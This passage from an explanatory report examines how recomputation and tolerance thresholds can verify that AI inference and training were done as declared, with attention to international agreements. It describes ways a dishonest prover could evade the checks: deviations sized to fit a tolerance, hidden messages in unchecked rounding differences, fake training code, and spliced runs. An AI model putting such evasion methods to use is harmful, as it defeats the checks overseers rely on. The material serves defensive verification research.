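The change in temperature went undetected because honest runs on A100s differed more from the verifier's H200 results than the runs with the wrong temperature did. The honest A100 runs had an average δ of 0.02, while the runs with the wrong temperature, which used an H200 like the verifier, averaged less than 0.005. When both parties used the same type and number of GPUs and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

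Detection rates therefore depend on which setups count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues also ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly with a different software package, from Hugging Face. The average δ was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. They left these runs out when setting the threshold, arguing that users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable. That is reasonable, but a prover who used this package honestly would risk failing the test. NCAR had to make a similar choice about which compilers to include in its ensemble. Adding more setups prevents false alarms but makes real deviations harder to detect.

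A failed check also doesn't show that the prover cheated. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the random numbers, so they didn't need a shared seed. One service's results were close to those of the 16-bit model, and another's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference.

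The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal values, which contain much more information than the choice of a token. Sending thousands of values per token would take a lot of bandwidth, so the prover multiplies them by a random matrix that the verifier also knows and sends only the few resulting numbers. This roughly preserves the distance between two lists of values. At false alarm rates below 1%, the method detected 4-bit weights 97% of the time with two tokens and every time with four. But it can't check how the prover chose the tokens, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods for critical applications.

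### How wide the tolerance should be

DiFR's thresholds come from measurements of honest runs. A verifier could instead calculate how large rounding errors can get, which requires no such runs. TAO uses both approaches. The two approaches give different tolerances for a sum of 4,096 single-precision numbers, which is about the length of many sums in language models.

Each addition has a relative rounding error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In the worst case, all the errors are as large as possible and point in the same direction. If all the numbers are positive, the relative error of the sum is then about

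4,096 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

In practice, some additions round up and others round down, so most of the error cancels. Like the distance covered in a random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps:

√4,096 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ = 64 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶.

A worst-case tolerance is therefore about 64 times looser than an honest prover usually needs. If all 4,096 numbers are close to 1, the typical error is about 0.016, but the worst-case tolerance is about 1. A prover that left out one of the numbers might still pass.

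If the numbers have mixed signs and nearly cancel, the tolerance can even be larger than the result itself.

Yao and colleagues also use a bound between the worst case and the typical error. If rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, the error exceeds λ·√n·u with a probability of at most about 2·exp(−λ²/2). They choose λ = 4, which gives a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the example and a probability of at most 0.07% that a sum exceeds it. But an operation can produce a million sums, so under this formula alone, hundreds could exceed the limit in an honest run. E3SM's developers had the same problem with 120 variables.

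To set their measured thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and compared the results of each operation across four types of GPU. They recorded the distribution of the differences for each operation, including the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum. They then took the largest value of each statistic across all inputs and pairs of GPUs and tripled it as a safety margin. This method doesn't assume that the differences are Gaussian, and they may not be.

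For most operations in Qwen3-8B, the measured differences were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while the calculated bounds were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². This gap of 100 to 1,000 times is even wider than in the example, partly because GPUs split a long sum among many threads, so each number goes through far fewer than 4,095 roundings. For the image model ResNet-152, the measured differences and the bounds were both around 10⁻⁵.

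TAO uses these thresholds to settle disputes. The prover's result stands unless somebody recomputes it and finds too large a difference. If that happens, the two parties divide the computation into parts and find the first part whose output is out of range. They repeat this on that part until only one operation is left. With two parts per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did between 0.4 and 1.2 times the work of a full pass through the model.

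Checking the last operation against the calculated bound requires no trusted party. If the result is within that bound but outside the tighter measured threshold, several people recompute the operation and vote, so the tighter check works only if most of the voters are honest.

The system raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%. But Yao and colleagues ran everything in single precision, whereas companies usually run language models with 16 bits or fewer. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the unit roundoff u is about 0.004, or 65,000 times as large as in single precision. It isn't clear how well such thresholds would work at that precision.

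### Recomputing part of a training run

Training involves a longer chain of computations than generating an answer, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. AFTUNE divides this chain into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers and a few training steps. The provider saves the values that enter and leave each block and sends the customer hashes of those values. Later, the customer chooses some blocks to check.

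A trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter, recomputes these blocks. The customer can therefore check a model without seeing its weights. The TEE first compares the hashes to make sure that the provider hasn't changed the saved data. It then starts from the saved inputs, recomputes the block and accepts the saved output y if

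‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ,

where ŷ is the recomputed output, τ is the tolerance, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. If the provider saved (3, 4) and the TEE gets (3, 4.01), the relative error is 0.01/5, or 0.002.

Starting every block from saved inputs serves the same purpose as feeding both machines the same tokens. Rounding differences from earlier blocks can't carry over, so the tolerance only has to cover differences that arise within one block.

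Jin and colleagues trained four models in bfloat16 on a GPU and recomputed blocks on an ordinary processor. The error in the weights grew with the number of layers and steps in a block, so larger blocks need a looser tolerance, but smaller blocks require the provider to save and hash data more often. For Qwen3-14B, blocks of two layers and four steps slowed training by 28%, while blocks of four layers and 16 steps slowed it by 11%.

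Yao and colleagues, by contrast, found that error did not grow steadily from a model's first layers to its last. They measured absolute differences in single precision, whereas Jin and colleagues measured relative differences, mostly in bfloat16, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

AFTUNE still needs exact repetition in one place. To save storage, the provider can keep the weights from only some steps and recompute the others when the customer asks for them. The recomputed weights must match the original hashes, so the provider's own hardware must reproduce them bit for bit.

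Jin and colleagues calculate their detection rates from the chance that a random sample includes a wrong block. If 10% of 1,000 blocks are wrong and the customer checks ten at random, the chance of checking at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For Llama 3.1 8B and 2,048 training examples, checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of detecting a provider who skipped half of the training steps. If the provider changes only one block, checking half of all blocks gives the customer only a 50% chance of finding it.

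These figures assume that recomputing a wrong block always reveals the error. Jin and colleagues give neither a value for τ nor a measured false alarm rate. They argue that false alarms are unlikely because the tampering they tested changed the results by far more than rounding did. The argument is plausible, but measuring the false alarm rate would require recomputing many honestly computed blocks and counting how many fail the check.

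Checking also takes much longer than training. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, training Llama 3.1 8B on the 2,048 examples took 76 seconds on the GPU, and recomputing one block in the TEE took 48 seconds. One TEE would need about 1.7 hours to check all of the roughly 128 blocks, or between five and six minutes to check 5% of them, though several TEEs could share the work.

### Deviations chosen to fit inside the tolerance

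Climate tests are designed to catch accidental errors, but a dishonest prover can choose an error's size and location so that it passes. Milroy and colleagues showed how easy this can be by designing two errors that CESM's nine-step test almost never detected. Measuring a test's power doesn't solve the problem, because the measurement covers only particular changes, and the prover can choose a different one.

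To test their tolerances, Yao and colleagues assumed a prover who knows the model, the input and the thresholds, and tried to change the model's prediction while keeping every operation within its tolerance. The table shows how often they succeeded. The ranges cover predictions with different original likelihoods.

| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 15–59% | 0% | 6–13% |
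| Bound with λ = 4 | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is a strong argument against worst-case tolerances. With the measured thresholds, all 1,250 attempts per model failed, and they still failed when the researchers tripled the thresholds. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate of this kind of attack is probably below about 0.25%. A better attack might succeed more often, so these failures don't prove that the measured thresholds are safe.

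The number format matters as much as the threshold. Jin and colleagues found that when a model runs in bfloat16, a deviation large enough to change its output is often no larger than an ordinary rounding difference, so no threshold can stop the attack in those cases without rejecting many honestly computed results. Single precision reduced the rounding differences by three to four orders of magnitude, well below the smallest harmful deviation they found, so they recommend it as the minimum for checking inference. Standard GPUs support single precision, but it doubles the memory per number and makes matrix multiplication much slower.

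For training, the results were better even in bfloat16. A harmful change to the weights had to be orders of magnitude larger than the error from recomputing a block. But this comparison covers a single change, so it doesn't show how far small deviations could add up over a long training run.

Sharing the seed also gives a prover fewer tokens to choose from. Karvonen and colleagues report that when two honest setups disagree about a token, there are usually only two or three candidates. They also tested a simpler check that uses the average probability of the tokens and needs no shared seed. A provider that adjusted its settings to pass this check could make it almost useless, but Token-DiFR remained accurate.

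Defenders of tolerance-based checks also reply that exploiting the tolerance isn't worthwhile. A provider who saves money by using a cheaper model changes the computation for every token, and such changes are the easiest to detect. Finding a small deviation that does something useful takes extra computation. Yao and colleagues argue that this would cost far more than the provider earns from the job. Jin and colleagues point out that customers expect an answer within seconds, though they call this time limit a practical obstacle rather than a guarantee. The cost argument is weaker still if the prover's motive isn't money.

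A prover may be able to exploit a tolerance without changing the model's answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* warns that differences nobody can check might carry hidden messages or help conceal additional computation. According to Cankaya's paper, statistical checks can limit how much information a prover hides this way but can't reduce it to zero. Cankaya therefore prefers exact recomputation, in which a result fails if a single bit differs.

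## Recomputation between parties who distrust each other

When a port fails NCAR's ensemble test, nobody disputes NCAR's authority to make that judgment. NCAR owns the reference machine, chose the threshold and decides how to treat borderline results. Two states checking each other's AI computations would have no party with that accepted authority. The prover benefits from a loose test and the verifier from a strict one, and either could gain from a wrong verdict.

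Tolerances like DiFR's and TAO's are set from honest runs, and the choice of those runs can favor one side. A prover that contributes some of the runs has a reason to submit unusually noisy ones, because they widen the tolerance for its later results. A verifier that picks the setups alone could leave out the prover's chips, and the prover's honest results might then fail.

### A document, two programs or a shared machine

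A written specification of the arithmetic could replace NCAR's reference machine. It would have to state the number format, the order of every sum, and the treatment of FMA, subnormals, mathematical functions and random numbers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list two further details that are easy to overlook. (The lead author is Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND, not the Baker of NCAR's test.)

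Integer sums are exact in any order only if no intermediate total overflows the number format. Suppose a chip stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 and replaces anything larger with 127. Then (127 + 50) − 50 gives 77, but 127 + (50 − 50) gives 127. If totals wrap around from 127 to −128 instead, the order doesn't matter. Some mixture-of-experts models create a separate problem because they send a token to a different subnetwork when the best one is full. The token's result then depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the verifier has to repeat the whole batch.

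Each state could write its own program from the document. Before relying on either program, they would run both on millions of test inputs and compare the outputs bit by bit. Any difference would expose a bug or an ambiguous sentence in the document. Having two separately written programs would also guard against errors like the one in tritify, where six machines agreed because they all ran the same wrong constant. A mistake in the document would still go undetected. And if the programs only approximate the prover's result, one may accept a result near the threshold while the other rejects it, so the agreement would have to specify whose verdict counts.

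RepOps is the closest thing to a common arithmetic today, but Donaghy and colleagues describe it as proprietary. A state that used it would depend on one company's code for both the original result and the check, and a defect in that code could produce matching hashes for a wrong result. Rivals would probably accept published rules more readily than somebody else's library.

The states could also run a machine together. In the "trusted cluster" that Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and guards the chips. The prover controls the space around them, blocks unauthorized signals and makes sure nobody carries data out. Ideally, the cluster outputs only whether a claim is correct. But if the verifier needs the same type of AI chip as the prover, that chip could contain a backdoor. An emulator avoids this problem because it runs on ordinary processors, which the verifier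 can buy from a supplier it trusts.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that a result is correct without revealing the input or having a second machine repeat the computation. But according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, such proofs require a deterministic computation, so the two sides would still have to agree on how the arithmetic is done.

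### What verification proposals ask for

Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose that the verifier repeat random segments of a training run, each from one saved set of weights to the next, and a random sample of the requests that a finished model has answered. They expect that repeating inference exactly will need no significant new research, and that integer arithmetic is the simplest way to do it. The evidence indicates that exact repetition is feasible even for large models when both sides use the same type of chip. For example, Cankaya got identical bits from repeated runs of GLM-4.6. The evidence is weaker for a verifier with other hardware, because Cankaya tested the emulator only on a small model.

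Scher and Thiergart also include partial re-running in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), but they call the mutually trusted computing infrastructure that re-running needs "a tall order". Their main objection is that the verifier's machine has to run the prover's code. In a world that needs such agreements, they write, a government might guard this code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They find it more promising to limit the connections between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128, so that the groups can answer text requests but can't efficiently train a large model together, and inspectors could check these limits without seeing any code.

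*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. In a summary of that work, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that shows whether a state is following the rules while both sides keep their most important secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make this possible.

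These are plans for future agreements, and Scher and Thiergart expected most of the mechanisms they reviewed to need years of development.

Recomputation can't reveal work that the prover never declared, so the proposals combine it with compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much work the prover's chips could have done and checks that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. A slow common arithmetic could make this accounting harder. Open-1B used only about 5% of its chips' theoretical speed. If a prover secretly found a faster way to get the same bits, it could declare the usual running time and use the time saved for undeclared work.

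A match also shows only that the declared program produces the declared result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe "training" code that only copies finished weights hidden in the data. Rerunning it would produce a perfect match. A prover could also join segments of different training runs and present them as one. Only the joins would be false, so a random sample would probably miss them. The RAND team suggests running tests that take little compute on every segment, randomizing the order of the training data and checking the code's structure, but says that new attacks might still defeat these measures.

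### Who pays for matching results

A common arithmetic can take more computing capacity from the side with the better chips. Donaghy and colleagues' rule makes every machine behave like the least capable one. Suppose one state's chips do 100 units of work per hour with their matrix units and 30 without them, while the other state's chips have no matrix units and do 25. If the common arithmetic rules out matrix units, the first state loses 70% of its capacity and the second loses nothing. The first state might refuse to sign an agreement for that reason alone.

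The prover would also have to use the slower arithmetic for all its declared work, because it can't know which records the verifier will choose. With an emulator, the verifier does the extra work instead, and only on the sample. Cankaya compares the work of recomputing 3,200 typical requests with a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many language models. The sample is about 0.001% of the day's computation. If emulation takes ten times as much work, the check adds about 0.01% to the day's computation.

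An expert interviewed by the RAND team gave a much higher overhead for emulating AI chips, around 10,000 times. At that overhead, the check would take about 10% of the day's computation, still far less than a fivefold slowdown of everything the prover does.

The verifier needs to know how the prover's chips round numbers. Researchers could work this out for NVIDIA's chips because anyone can rent them. A state that designs its own chips would have to document their arithmetic or let the verifier test some of the chips.

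### How many records to check

Cankaya assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that breaks the rules only if it expects to get away with it. To deter such a party, the verifier can check a small random sample. As with AFTUNE's blocks, the probability of finding at least one false record depends on the share p that is false and the number k that the verifier checks:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

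If 0.1% of records are misreported (p = 0.1%) and the verifier checks 3,200 at random (k = 3,200), the chance of finding at least one misreported record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 0.96. Checking 32,000 records gives the same chance of detection when only 0.01% are misreported. The total number of records makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The prover must hand over hashes of its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. It must also store the records, and the RAND team estimates that this storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

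The formula assumes that each record gives the verifier an independent chance to detect falsification. Cankaya's 3,200 records come from 50 batches of 64 requests each. If a prover falsifies every request in 0.1% of its batches, the verifier has only 50 independent chances, and the probability of detection falls from 96% to 5%. If the verifier can recompute one request without the others in its batch, drawing each request from a different batch would solve this.

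The formula also assumes that the check never rejects an honest record. A test with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, used 1,000 times on honest work, raises five alarms on average. The chance that it raises none is less than 1%.

This makes small amounts of cheating hard to detect. In a sample of 3,200 honest records, the same test raises about 16 alarms. If 0.1% of the records are false, it raises about 19. Chance alone typically moves the count by about four, so the verifier can't tell the two cases apart. With about 45,000 records, the difference would be three times as large as the typical chance variation. Even then, the verifier would have to know the false alarm rate very precisely. If it were 0.6% instead of 0.5%, an honest prover would look just like one who had falsified 0.1% of the records, however large the sample. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*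 (2026) presents a similar view of AI workflows whose results vary between runs.

A test needs a false alarm rate below about 1 in 60,000 to have less than a 5% chance of any false alarm in 3,200 honest records. Demonstrating such a rate with reasonable confidence would take nearly 190,000 honest trials without a single false alarm, and TAO's developers ran 1,000.

### What a mismatch can mean

With exact matching, harmless rounding differences no longer cause alarms if the prover has recorded everything that affects the bits. A mismatch could still occur without cheating if an honest prover recorded the wrong software version, either side's program had a bug, or a chip malfunctioned. Cankaya therefore goes a little too far in writing that exact matching removes "any plausible deniability".

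Silent data corruption is a wrong result that a machine returns without reporting an error. Google and Meta published early papers on the problem in their data centers in 2021. About one in 1,000 of Meta's machines had it, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

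Baker, Kulp and colleagues call hardware errors "very rare" and cite two studies of memory errors, from 2011 and 2015, with rates of up to one and up to thirty per billion hours of operation. Meta's six events amount to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or about 280 per billion. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the memory studies counted a different kind of error, but Meta's rate is more relevant here, and it includes only corruption that somebody noticed.

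Even at Meta's rate, a brief fault would hardly ever explain a mismatch in a sample. If the 3,200 records took 100 GPU-hours to produce, the chance that a brief fault affected any of them would be about 1 in 35,000. Lasting faults are a bigger concern. If one machine in 1,000 corrupted all its output, 0.1% of the records would be wrong, the same share as in Cankaya's example of cheating. Real faults probably do much less damage, since operators would soon notice a machine that got everything wrong. But *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) points out that faults can be intermittent and that error-correcting codes don't catch all of them.

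A faulty chip may produce recognizable errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated defects in the circuits of a GPU. Some defects turned numbers into zero, infinity or "not a number". When defects flipped bits, they usually flipped more than one, and the wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals that matched the groups in which a GPU runs its threads. An investigator could look for these patterns, although a cheat who knew them could imitate them.

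### When repeating the check helps

Repeating a computation can narrow down the cause of a mismatch. The table shows what the two sides would typically find with exact matching.

| Cause | Verifier repeats its check | Prover repeats the job on the original chip | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief fault in the verifier's chip | Mismatch disappears | Matches the record | Match |
| Bug in the verifier's program | Same mismatch | Matches the record | Similar jobs fail |
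| Wrong software version in the record | Same mismatch | Matches only with the version really used | Jobs with the same error fail |
| Lasting fault in the prover's chip | Same mismatch | Often matches the record | Jobs from that chip fail |
| Brief fault in the prover's chip | Same mismatch | Differs from the record | Match |
| False record | Same mismatch | Differs from the record | Fail if they are false too |

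When the verifier repeats its own check, it can rule out only a brief fault in its own chip. To tell a single false record from a brief fault in the prover's chip, it has to check more records. A brief fault or a rare lapse is plausible if hundreds of others match, but several more failures on different chips would make a brief fault implausible.

A prover could try to make cheating look like a lasting fault by attributing all its false records to one defective chip. The verifier could then ask to test that chip. A real lasting fault should often reproduce the same wrong bits from the same input, but an intermittent one might not.

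Repeating a test with a tolerance helps only if the false alarms are independent. If an honest result has a 0.5% chance of failing each time, the chance that it fails twice in a row is 0.005², or 1 in 40,000. But if the prover's chip always rounds one operation differently from the verifier's, the same honest result may fail every time. The two sides should also agree in advance how many times to repeat a test, because otherwise each could stop as soon as it got the result it wanted.

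An agreement could also allow a small number of unexplained mismatches. If the verifier checks 3,200 records and accepts one mismatch, its chance of detecting 0.1% misreporting falls from 96% to 83%. Checking 5,000 records would bring the chance back to 96%. The allowance adds little work, but it would let the prover submit an occasional false record and still pass.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that a verifier with an ambiguous finding first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. The verifier could then check more records from the suspicious chips or dates. If doubts remained, inspectors could get access to more information, and in an extreme case the prover might have to switch off some of its chips during the investigation.

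More access may be necessary because a cluster that reports only whether results match hides evidence that could clear an honest prover, even though it protects the prover's secrets. Someone has to see which values differ, and by how much, to recognize a faulty chip or a wrong library version. The two sides could agree beforehand that the cluster will release a few kilobytes of data about the differing values after a mismatch. The RAND team warns that even this could reveal parts of an algorithm.

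### How negotiators might argue

A negotiator who wants exact matching would argue that it leaves no threshold to dispute and no room to hide a small deviation. Exact matching also protects some ways of choosing the sample from manipulation. Suppose the prover saves space by storing only records whose hashes fall within a certain range. With a tolerance, the prover could change a result slightly until its hash fell inside or outside that range, and so decide which records the verifier can see. The RAND team notes that exact repetition would catch such changes if they altered the output.

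The other side's negotiator would reply that exact matching requires too much disclosure. The prover would have to reveal its chip type, software versions and batch sizes, and report every update. A new library could invalidate the verifier's emulator. A tolerance lets each side use its own chips and improve its software without asking permission. It might also make a crisis less likely, because a single wrong bit wouldn't count as a violation.

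Tolerances are easiest to justify when the verifier is looking for large violations, such as a different model or a skipped half of a training run. For small violations, false alarms are a serious problem between rivals, because a verifier that regularly accuses an honest prover will lose credibility, and a dishonest prover can blame every failed check on rounding. For inference, exact matching with an emulator therefore seems better, since it barely changes the prover's speed and leaves most of the extra computation to the party that wants the check. Training is harder, because the existing emulator doesn't cover it and using a common arithmetic slows down all of the prover's work. Negotiators may have to settle for a tolerance for training at first.
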